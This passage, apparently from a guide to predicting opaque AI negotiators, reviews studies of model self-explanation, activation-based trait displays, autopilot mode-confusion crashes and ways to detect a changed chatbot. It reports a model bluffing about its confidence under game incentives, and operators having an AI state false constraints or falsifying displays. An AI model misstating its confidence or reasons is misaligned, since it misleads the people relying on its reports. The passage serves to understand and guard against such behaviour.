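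The model still bluffed on real maths questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but 74% of the time in it. The gap between its average confidence on right and wrong answers also halved in the game, from 0.29 to 0.14, so its reported confidence was a less useful guide to which questions it could answer.

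Scepticism only partly solves the problem. The model's bluffing would eliminate an estimated 68% of what a trusting user could gain from delegation. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would still suffer about 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. These percentages were calculated for hypothetical users rather than measured in people, and the experiment used a simple game with one language model, so they may not apply elsewhere.

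The study covers reports of confidence, but the same incentive applies to stated reasons. If sellers give way whenever an AI buyer mentions a fixed budget, its operator has a reason to make it mention one in every negotiation. Sellers who notice will stop believing it, and even a buyer with a truly fixed budget will then have no easy way to convince them.

### Asking for a rule that can turn out wrong

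An explanation that only fits past moves leaves a person unsure what the other side intends, as the NATO players were in the Svalbard wargame. An explanation is more useful if it rules out some possible behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 3. When explaining code that contained a function with inputs named "max" and "min", the model gave the wrong range for the numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 attempts. One possible explanation was that the names had misled it, which implies that different names should prevent the error. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

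Researchers turned thousands of explanations of models' past decisions into yes/no questions about whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, then ran the edits to find the answers. Some of the causes would have been hard to guess. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Models trained on these questions got better at predicting their own behaviour, including in kinds of cases they had not trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations had weaker and more mixed results.

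The supplier can ask the retailer's chatbot for the same kind of commitment:

1. Choose a case that will soon come up, such as an order twice the usual size, and write down a forecast and the baseline rule's prediction.
2. Ask a question with a definite answer: "If I double the order, will you pay more than $9 a unit?" An answer about valuing long-term partnerships doesn't count.
3. Write down a second forecast that takes the answer into account.
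4. Propose the larger order and record what the chatbot does.
5. Score both forecasts, and repeat with other rules.

The question is most informative when the chatbot's answer differs from the baseline. The supplier should also propose the larger order in a new conversation if possible. Otherwise, the chatbot may follow the rule it stated only because the rule is still in its context. The supplier could then rely on the rule for the rest of that conversation, but wouldn't know whether the chatbot normally bargains that way.

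Scoring the supplier's forecasts from before and after the chatbot's answers shows whether the added confidence is justified. Suppose the answers typically lead the supplier to raise a forecast from 60% to 85%. Under the Brier score, the higher forecast does better on average only if the predicted event happens more than 72.5% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. If it happens 65% of the time, the supplier would have done better to ignore the answers.

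A good record on small orders may not carry over to large ones. In Payne's wargames, Claude's actions matched its signals much more often at low levels of force than at higher ones, and an adversary could keep minor promises to build trust before breaking a major one. Before relying on a rule in a large deal, the supplier should test it in a case where following it costs the retailer a significant sum.

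## Using displays of an AI's internal state

A chatbot can state a rule about its own behaviour and then break it. Someone with access to the system can look instead at the numbers behind its decisions. In a simple formula, these are the weights on each fact. In a game-playing agent, they can be the points it expects from each move. In a language model, they are *activations*, the values the network computes as it processes text. A person facing an opaque counterpart can't inspect any of these, but someone with access might be able to display them.

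### Weights and expected rewards

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on the simplest case, with 3,800 people. In the first two, participants guessed what price a formula would predict for an apartment. The formula used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

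People who saw the weights of the two-fact formula guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights, apparently because eight weights, unlike two, are too many to use in one's head.

Seeing the weights did not help people catch mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout nearly eliminated this difference, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they wrote down their own price before learning about the formula. A forecaster can easily write down their own estimate first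 too.

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), 124 people predicted which of four objects an AI-controlled tank would attack at each of 14 decisions. For each possible attack, the AI estimated how many future points of each type it would earn, then chose the attack with the highest total. *Reward bars* showed these estimates. *Saliency maps* showed which objects affected the estimates most. To make the maps, software changed one property of an object, such as its health, and coloured the object more brightly if an estimate changed a lot. Participants saw the bars, the maps, both or neither, but only after each prediction, so a display could help only with later predictions.

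People who saw both displays described the agent's strategy better than people who saw neither, but were not reliably better at predicting its moves. On three of the 14 decisions, they were the least accurate group, and the people without displays were the most accurate. The group with both displays also had a lot to read, and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a shorter report of the same experiment).

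Reward bars seemed to help most in three decisions involving enemy tanks. Many participants expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city, but it attacked something else. The agent earned points for forts, towns and cities, but none for tanks. The bars gave people a chance to notice this, which they would not have guessed from common sense. Even so, 77% of all participants got one of these decisions wrong.

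Saliency maps have a weaker record. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves equally well with the maps as with plain screenshots. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) warns that researchers often interpret the maps in ways no observation could refute, for example by saying an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

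### Turning activations into a score

A language model has far too many activations for anyone to read directly. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab reduce them to a few trait scores, using the same idea as the persona vectors described earlier. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta whose internal numbers are public. For empathy, the method works like this:

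1. Write five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment, and 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job. Have the model answer every question under every instruction, which gives 400 replies.
2. Have another language model rate the replies, and discard any that don't show the intended trait.
3. Average the activations for the empathetic replies and for the unempathetic ones, then subtract the unempathetic average from the empathetic one. The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations.
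4. During a conversation, record the activations a at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model replies. Measure how far they lie along the direction:

   score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

5. Divide the score by the most extreme values found in simulated conversations, so that every trait runs from −1 to 1, and show it on a circular chart.

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 3) for empathetic replies and (1, 1) for unempathetic ones. The direction v is the difference between these averages, (4, 2), and ‖v‖² is 4² + 2² = 20. If the current activations are (2, 1), the score before rescaling is (2 × 4 + 1 × 2)/20 = 0.5. The average empathetic reply would score 1.3 and the average unempathetic one 0.3, so the current score is closer to the unempathetic average.

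The researchers used the same method for toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. To check the scores, they wrote 100 sets of instructions for each trait, asking for levels from 1 to 10. The scores rose almost linearly with the requested level, which explained at least 90% of their variation for every trait. This is good evidence that the scores reflect what the model has been told to be like. It is weaker evidence that they reflect what its replies are like, because the researchers did not compare the scores with readers' judgements of the replies.

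### Predicting traits from a system prompt

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each person wrote a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show various traits. The researchers compared these predictions with scores from a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed.

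| Expected too much | Expected too little | No clear error |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging, casual, honest, funny, factual, empathetic, antisocial | Serious, sycophantic, formal, respectful | Unempathetic, social, hallucinatory, discouraging |

People's predictions were furthest off for seriousness. They were generally too optimistic, expecting more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores showed. But their predictions tended to rise and fall with the scores, so they had some idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait.

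Some of the scores were also doubtful. When Karny and colleagues checked them, the requested level explained only 34% of the variation in the score for hallucination (made-up facts) and about 57% for sycophancy. The finding that people expected too much factual accuracy is therefore weak. The researchers add that their rating scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

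About half of the participants then saw their chatbot's scores before talking to it. They rated the display 6.0 out of 7 for helpfulness and trusted the chatbot more than the other participants did (5.6 against 5.1 out of 7). But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and they did not revise their prompts more often. All participants predicted the chatbot's traits before the display appeared, so the study couldn't show whether the display improved those predictions.

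### The randomised study of 2026

The 2026 study tested this with 246 people in the United States. Each person had two sessions, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bold chatbot willing to role-play. In each session, they read the system prompt, rated six traits from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Nobody saw a display in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly divided participants into three groups.

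| Group | People | What they saw in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 81 | Definitions of the traits |
| Static display | 85 | A chart of scores calculated from the system prompt, which never changed |
| Live display | 80 | A chart updated after every message, a history of each score, and an alert for the largest change |

The researchers divided the ratings by ten to put them on the same scale as the scores, then calculated each person's error across the six traits:

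error = √[(1/6) × Σ (rating − score)²]

In the first session, the average error was about 0.6 to 0.7, or six to seven points on the original rating scale, and chatting did not reduce it. For the assistant, the average error against the scores from the system prompt rose from 0.57 before the conversation to 0.63 after it. For the role-playing chatbot, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71.

These errors look large, but the study has no baseline to compare them with. Someone who rated every trait as zero, without reading the system prompt, would have an error equal to the typical size of the scores. If that size were 0.5, they would have been more accurate than the average participant.

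The main result measures error as the gap between people's ratings after the second conversation and the average scores during it. People with either display had smaller errors than the control group (effect size −0.36), and people with the live display had smaller errors than those with the static one (effect size −0.32). An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. If errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a display would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time. A random person with the live display would have a smaller error than a random person with the static one about 59% of the time.

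These improvements are modest and occurred mostly with the harder role-playing chatbot. The live display's advantage over the static one is less certain. It did not appear when the researchers compared people's ratings with the scores at the start or end of the conversation, and they had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

The control group's ratings of their own ability to predict the AI rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale over the study. The groups with displays showed no such rise, and Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays tempered overconfidence. This would be unusual and useful, since GPT-4's explanations in Hong and Roth's study raised confidence much more than accuracy. But the control group's rise was barely statistically significant, and the researchers did not report directly testing whether it differed from the change in the other groups. Participants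 also rated only their general ability, without giving probabilities for particular predictions, so nobody can check whether their confidence matched their success rate.

### Better forecasts, or ratings closer to the display?

All of these errors measure how far people's ratings were from the internal scores, which are the numbers the display shows. Suppose people guess the temperature of a room, and only half can see a thermometer. If the researcher scores every guess against that thermometer, the people who can see it will do better even if it is broken.

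The problem is clearest in the ratings people gave before chatting in the second session. The groups with displays had the chart next to the form, and the researchers marked their answers against the chart's scores. The researchers describe this mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

The paper defends its main result by pointing out that people had to judge the whole conversation, while the chart showed one moment at a time. This rules out simply copying a single answer from the chart, but people could still have averaged its readings, and that average would depend on the readings being right. The defence doesn't show that a chatbot with a low empathy score will write less caring replies.

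One participant with the live display asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends. They ignored the display, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score on the display had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. That disagreement would give the participant an overall error of 0.56 even if their other five ratings were perfect. But the replies read as supportive, so the participant would probably have been right to predict that the next one would be kind. The score may have reflected something not apparent in the text, but the researchers would need evidence that it predicted something visible, such as a cold reply later on, to show that.

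In another case, the live score matched a participant's impression. This participant, who had the static display, thought the assistant was "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −7 out of 10. The chart still showed a slightly positive score from the system prompt, but the live score, which the participant could not see, had dropped after a question about retirement savings and averaged about −0.5 for the rest of the conversation. This suggests that the scores reflect the text at least some of the time.

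Another problem is where zero falls on the scale. In the example with two activations, even the average unempathetic reply scored 0.3, so the chart would label it "empathetic". Rescaling would not fix this, because a positive score divided by a positive number is still positive. The researchers' check would not detect the problem either, since scores can rise in a straight line wherever zero falls. In the real study, scores fell on both sides of zero, so the problem is probably milder. Still, people may have made some of their errors because they did not know what the researchers' zero meant, and a display could reduce those errors without teaching them anything about the chatbot's behaviour.

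Games provide a better test because anyone can count the moves. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) calculated similar directions for Qwen 2.5-7B, another small open model. When they added the altruism direction to the model's activations, its average gift to another player rose from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model does as well as how it writes.

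The forgiveness direction was less reliable. Adding it made the model sound more forgiving, but the model trusted its partner with less money in a game where the partner had already betrayed it. The model described small payments of around $30 as a careful way to rebuild confidence. A negotiator who saw a high forgiveness score might therefore wrongly expect a larger payment.

Sun and Zhang changed the activations, whereas a display only reads them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Frising and Balcells in which personality directions worked well for detecting traits but less well for changing behaviour. It also cites Bhandari et al., who found that the directions for different personality traits were not independent. If the directions for the six traits in the MIT display are not independent either, the six scores contain less information than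 they seem to.

To find out whether displays improve forecasts, researchers could ask people to predict a chatbot's visible behaviour. Before each reply, participants would give the probability that the chatbot will, for example, disagree with them or raise its offer. Judges who can't see the display would record what the chatbot did. One group would see the real display, another would see none, and a third would unknowingly see scores from someone else's conversation. Brier scores would show which group forecast best and whether any group beat a simple baseline rule. If the group with the wrong scores became just as confident as the group with the real ones, the confidence would come from having a display, whether or not its scores were real.

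### Who could supply a display for an adversary's system?

Calculating these scores requires the model's activations while it is running. In a negotiation, only a few sources could supply them.

| Supplier | How they could get access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's operator | By running the model itself or getting the developer's help | It may gain if the other side misreads its AI |
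| The model's developer | It may already have access | The operator is its customer |
| An independent auditor | With the operator's permission | The operator could change the system after the audit |
| The forecaster | By running a copy, if the model is public | The operator's instructions are still unknown |

Karny and colleagues warn that a company could falsify a display, for instance by showing less sycophancy than it measured. An operator could also mislead people by choosing which accurate scores to show. A retailer might truthfully report that its chatbot is high in empathy, but a supplier would learn little from this about how much the chatbot is willing to pay.

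Running a copy of the model avoids having to trust the operator, but the scores depend on everything the model has read, including its private instructions. A supplier who guesses those instructions will get scores based on the guess. The supplier would also need to calculate new directions for each model. Even within the Llama family, the MIT researchers took their scores from layer 20 of the smaller model and layer 11 of the larger one.

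A forecaster without access to a model's internal state can still use some of these findings. For example, they can see what kind of conversation the model is having. As mentioned earlier, emotional exchanges can pull a model away from its usual assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that questions about the model's own nature had a similar effect inside three open models, while coding and other well-defined tasks kept them in character. A closed model may behave differently, so these findings are a reason to be less certain in such conversations rather than to predict a particular change.

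Finding out what the system is rewarded for also helps. If a supplier learns that a retailer judges its chatbot by how late the retailer pays its suppliers, the supplier might expect the chatbot to give way on price before payment dates. Common sense about what a buyer ought to want could lead to the wrong forecast, as with the enemy tanks.

The supplier can also build a simple formula from past deals, using perhaps two facts, such as order size and days left in the quarter. The formula may be unrelated to how the chatbot works, but the supplier can apply it in their head and test it against the usual baseline rule.

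## Noticing when an AI stops behaving as expected

A formula built from past deals works only while the chatbot keeps bargaining the same way. If the retailer rewrites the chatbot's instructions, the supplier's forecasts can suddenly become wrong, and several deals may pass before the supplier notices. Airline pilots have had a similar problem since autopilots gained many settings in the 1980s, and investigators have reconstructed some of the resulting accidents second by second.

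A *mode* is a setting or state that changes how a system responds to the same input. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. It often leads to an *automation surprise*, in which the system does something the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

The typical sequence starts when the autopilot changes mode, perhaps because the pilot pressed the wrong button or because it switched by itself, for instance on reaching a target altitude. A small label on a display changes, but the pilot is busy and keeps predicting from the old mode. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays. They notice, for example, that the aircraft has flown through an altitude where it should have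 levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions are normal for someone bargaining with an opaque AI.

### What experienced pilots did not know

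The same two researchers had earlier surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they did not understand. The pilots' stories are useful, although only 15% of those who received the survey answered it, and those with a story to tell may have been more eager to reply.

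In one report, the crew had programmed the aircraft to begin its descent at a calculated point, but it flew past that point without descending. Air traffic control had made them cruise lower than planned, and they had not entered the new altitude. When they started the descent, the flight computer dropped the aircraft at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The computer was following its rules both times. Another 28 reports described the autopilot changing mode without a command from the crew.

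Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots in a training simulator, including 14 who had flown modern automated cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average. They asked each pilot how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power, and below 64 knots it pushes the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 left out the step of disconnecting it. Some argued later that they could have held the throttles back by hand, but a pilot who doesn't expect the throttles to move has no reason to hold them.

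People are bad at noticing when something disappears. The researchers also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

Several pilots were surprised by how little they knew, because they had never thought about these situations. In ordinary flying they could stick to a few familiar modes, so the gaps in their mental models rarely caused trouble. This suggests that the survey understated the problem, since pilots cannot report gaps they don't know about.

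People's understanding of a system also varies a lot between situations. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86% across the events. Someone who can explain what a system did in one situation may therefore have little idea what it will do in another.

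### A descent of 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying as Air Inter 148 hit a mountain near Strasbourg at night, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had told the co-pilot that they would descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

The A320's autopilot accepted either an angle or a rate of descent. Pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same small window, where "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees and "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The letters identifying the mode were about a third the size of the digits.

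The two commands are very different. The rate of descent for a given angle is

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute. Air Inter 148 was flying at about 180 knots, so an angle of 3.3 degrees would give 180 × 101.3 × 0.0577, or about 1,050 feet per minute, in still air. It had a headwind, which would reduce that rate. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) puts the intended rate at about 800 feet per minute. The actual descent was therefore three to four times as fast as the crew intended.

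Investigators could not establish how this happened, but they considered two explanations "quite probable". The captain may have thought the autopilot was in angle mode when it was in rate mode. Or he may have known it was in rate mode and dialled in 33 out of habit, because he had just briefed 3.3. Only the first is mode confusion, but in both cases he expected a gentle descent and had 58 seconds to discover that he was wrong.

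| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 58 | The descent begins |
| 44 | The rate of descent passes 1,000 feet per minute |
| About 40 | The display of the rate turns amber and stays amber |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below its planned path |
| 28 | The captain notices that the airspeed is high and extends the airbrakes |
| 18 | The aircraft is about 550 feet too low at a point where the crew should have checked its height |
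| 16 | The captain says, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend" |
| 1 | An automatic voice calls out a height of 200 feet |

For the first 26 seconds, the aircraft was not yet below its planned path, so a pilot who checked only the altitude would have found nothing wrong. The rate of descent already showed the problem, but the crew seem to have checked neither. Air traffic control had brought them in at an awkward angle, and they were busy lining up with the runway.

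The captain saw one symptom, excess speed, and corrected it with the airbrakes without asking why a gentle descent should make the aircraft accelerate. Someone who explains away each of a chatbot's odd replies is making much the same mistake, though with more time to think and usually less at stake.

Both pilots were new to the A320, with about 160 and 60 hours on it, and Air Inter had not fitted the equipment that warns crews of approaching ground. The display was therefore only part of the cause, but it was the easiest part to fix. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* reports that the display later showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300".

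The investigators also found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, in which crews had confused the same modes. Neither the manufacturer nor other airlines knew about them. One airline had quietly banned its crews from using the angle mode. Enough people had been surprised to reveal a pattern, but nobody had combined their reports.

### A protection that was off and a function nobody had described

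The crew of Asiana 214 probably had a clearer display than the Air Inter crew, but they expected a protection that was not active. In July 2013, their Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to bring it down. The aircraft began to climb instead, because it was below the altitude set in the autopilot. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle.

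That second action put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls airspeed. According to *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. All three later told investigators that they had believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft at the chosen speed, as it normally did.

The crew almost restored the protection by accident. Each pilot had a switch for a *flight director*, which displays steering guidance. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have made the autothrottle control speed again. According to slides from the NTSB, the American accident investigator, the crew switched them off and on, but never had both off together. One pilot called out "speed" when the aircraft was at 90 feet and 110 knots, too late to avoid hitting the ground short of the runway. About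 99% of those on board survived.

The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and failing to watch the airspeed. It also found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described the automation inadequately, which made such an error more likely. These findings are compatible because the crew could have seen the falling speed without understanding the autothrottle, but a better mental model would have given them more reason to look.

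In the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots had not been told about MCAS, a function that moved the tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and Indonesia's accident investigators later concluded that this had made it harder for crews to respond.

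The missing description explains less about the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, because by then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the behaviour and how to stop it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They did not know about MCAS either, but they switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail surface and reached their destination. They could predict that the nose would keep going down without knowing the cause. For a forecaster, too, recognising that the old pattern has ended is often more urgent than explaining why.

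### Where an opponent differs from a cockpit

These accidents happened under conditions that unusually favoured the operator. An airliner comes with manuals, its pilots train for months, and its manufacturer wants them to predict its behaviour correctly. After Air Inter 148, everybody had an interest in making the display clearer. A retailer whose chatbot starts offering suppliers worse terms has no similar reason to tell them, and may well profit if they find out late.

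A long run of normal behaviour is weaker evidence about an adversary than about an autopilot, because an adversary may be saving a change of behaviour for a large deal. This is especially true if the adversary's operator knows which cases the other side is watching. An autopilot has no aim opposed to the pilot's and does not time its mode changes for busy moments, though pilots change settings most at those moments.

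Pilots can also disconnect an autopilot and fly by hand, but a supplier can't take over the retailer's side of the negotiation. The nearest equivalent is to delay the deal, ask for a human buyer or accept a smaller order, and these options are worth arranging before anything goes wrong.

The accidents are still relevant in one respect. If people miss changes that a system's designers are trying to show them, they will probably miss more when an operator has no wish to show any.

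### Four ways an AI counterpart can change

An update is the most obvious reason for an AI to stop behaving as expected. Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed that updating an AI that advises people can make it more accurate but make the person and the AI worse as a team, because the person has learned when to trust the old version and the new one makes mistakes in different places. On three prediction tasks, standard training methods did not produce updates compatible with what users had learned. They proposed a training method that penalises new mistakes more heavily.

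An invented example shows how much this can matter to a forecaster. A scheduling AI gets 80 of 100 delivery dates right, and the 20 it gets wrong are all the rush orders. A customer who knows this can predict every success and failure. An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 90%, but only four of its ten mistakes are now rush orders. A customer who still expects it to fail only on rush orders will correctly predict 74 successes and four failures, so the customer's accuracy falls from 100% to 78%. Simply predicting that the AI will always be right would now be 90% accurate.

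Operators can also change a system's private instructions without changing the model. The supplier may be unable to distinguish this from an update, or may not notice any change. These changes are in one respect harder to deal with than updates, because an operator can switch between sets of instructions from one day or customer to the next, much as players in RAND's wargame chose different autonomy settings for their weapons. The supplier may then see two patterns of behaviour mixed together and mistake them for randomness.

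A long conversation can change an AI's behaviour even if nobody changes the system. The context grows with each message, and some applications shorten or drop the earliest messages when it becomes too long. A concession that the chatbot agreed to in its fifth message may have no influence on its sixtieth. Tools that display drift in a model's traits might reveal some of these changes, but only to someone with access to the model. Someone negotiating without that access can restate the agreed terms from time to time and check whether the chatbot still accepts them.

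Finally, the task can change while the system stays the same, sometimes in ordinary ways. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) describes a participant who watched an AI agent make a set of slides and then asked it to remove a block of text from one of them. The participant was confused because the edit seemed to take longer than creating all the other slides.

### When an agent fails without a sign

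That participant was one of 31 people who had never used an AI agent before. Shome and colleagues asked them to do simple jobs, such as planning a holiday, with OpenAI's Operator or Manus, two agents that can operate a web browser. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot.

Operator generally froze when this happened, without an error message, and many people did not realise that anything had failed. One participant said, "I didn't realize it was failing." Like the pilots who overlooked the missing markings, these users had to notice that something was absent. Others blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. Some also misread Operator's requests that they take over the browser. When it needed them to log in to a slide-making website, they thought it was handing back the whole job.

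Participants' ratings barely reflected these problems. Operator averaged 88.8 out of 100 on a standard usability scale for holiday planning, and participants often gave generous ratings even when a task had failed, perhaps because they enjoyed the novelty. The researchers did not ask for forecasts, and both products have probably changed since, so the study is better evidence that people overlook failures than of how often current agents fail. Still, it suggests that surprise is a poor signal that an AI has stopped working as expected.

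### A run of misses

A written record of forecasts is more reliable than that feeling, but it can also mislead, because even good forecasters have unlucky runs. Suppose a supplier gives an 80% chance that the chatbot will raise its offer after a refusal, and this has proved about right over many deals. Even if the chatbot never changes, there is about a 17% chance of at least one run of three misses in 30 deals. Such a run can seem alarming because the chance of missing on any particular three deals is only 0.2³, or 0.8%.

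The supplier can interpret a run of misses better with a Bayesian update, like the one used earlier to identify types of negotiator. At the start of a new quarter, the supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that the retailer has changed the chatbot. An unchanged chatbot raises its offer 80% of the time. The supplier has no idea what to expect from a changed one, so it assumes 50%. Each miss then multiplies the odds of a change by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each hit by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

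| Deal | Did the chatbot raise its offer? | Chance that it has changed | Forecast for the next deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | | 10% | 77% |
| 1 | Yes | 6% | 78% |
| 2 | No | 15% | 76% |
| 3 | Yes | 10% | 77% |
| 4 | No | 21% | 74% |
| 5 | No | 40% | 68% |
| 6 | No | 63% | 61% |

After four deals, the supplier has missed two but still has good reason to think that nothing has changed. Two deals later, a change is more likely than not. The forecast should fall only to 61%, because the old pattern has probably ended but the supplier has little evidence about the new one.

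A supplier who kept forecasting 80% would have a Brier score of 0.44 over these six deals. Lowering the forecasts as in the table gives 0.39, which is much worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Careful updating reduces the damage from a change but can't prevent it, because the first few misses have to happen before the supplier can learn from them.

The baseline rule "it will do what it did last time" correctly predicts three of the six deals, assuming the chatbot raised its offer in the deal just before these six. The supplier's old mental model correctly predicts only two. One extra correct prediction proves nothing, but it is a useful warning when a simple rule starts to beat a mental model, because the rule adapts to a change after one deal and the mental model may never adapt.

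The starting probability matters as much as the misses. If the retailer had announced a new version of the chatbot, the supplier might have started by estimating a 40% chance of a meaningful change. The same results would then raise that estimate to 51% after only two deals and 91% after six. An announcement is a reason to lower confidence before the first miss. The pilots in these accidents might have done so if they had noticed the change of mode.

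### A procedure for catching a stale forecast

1. Decide in advance what would count as a surprise, and write it next to the forecast. "No higher offer within two messages of a refusal" is specific enough. Include things that might fail to appear, such as a reply, a usual question or a confirmation.
2. Watch something that changes early. The final price of a deal is like the altitude of Air Inter 148, which looked acceptable for almost half of the descent. The size of the chatbot's first concession may reveal a change sooner, as the rate of descent did.
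3. Record the last ten forecasts alongside those of the baseline rule. Set a limit that will trigger a review, such as five misses in ten for forecasts made at 80%. If nothing has changed, any given ten forecasts will reach that limit only about 3% of the time, though checking after every deal will produce more false alarms. If the true hit rate has dropped to 50%, the first ten forecasts will reach it about 62% of the time, so the limit can miss a real change.
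4. Widen the uncertainty as soon as there is news of an update, a new operator or a different kind of task. With a 40% chance of a meaningful change, an 80% forecast becomes 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. For an event that rarely happens, use its usual frequency in place of the 50%.
5. Retest old cases. Keep a set of ten or so past situations with the chatbot's replies, and repeat them in new conversations when a repeat costs little. Include cases it used to handle well, since an update can introduce mistakes there. Compare rates and not single answers. If the chatbot used to raise its offer 80% of the time, seven raises in ten are unremarkable, but four or fewer would happen by luck less than 1% of the time.
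6. Compare notes with other people who deal with the same system, where the law and any contracts allow it. Two suppliers with three odd deals each may be able to see a pattern that neither could see alone.
7. If the retests confirm a change, start a new record, and return to cheap tests and small orders until it contains enough cases to support a confident forecast. Keep the old record as well, because the operator may switch back.
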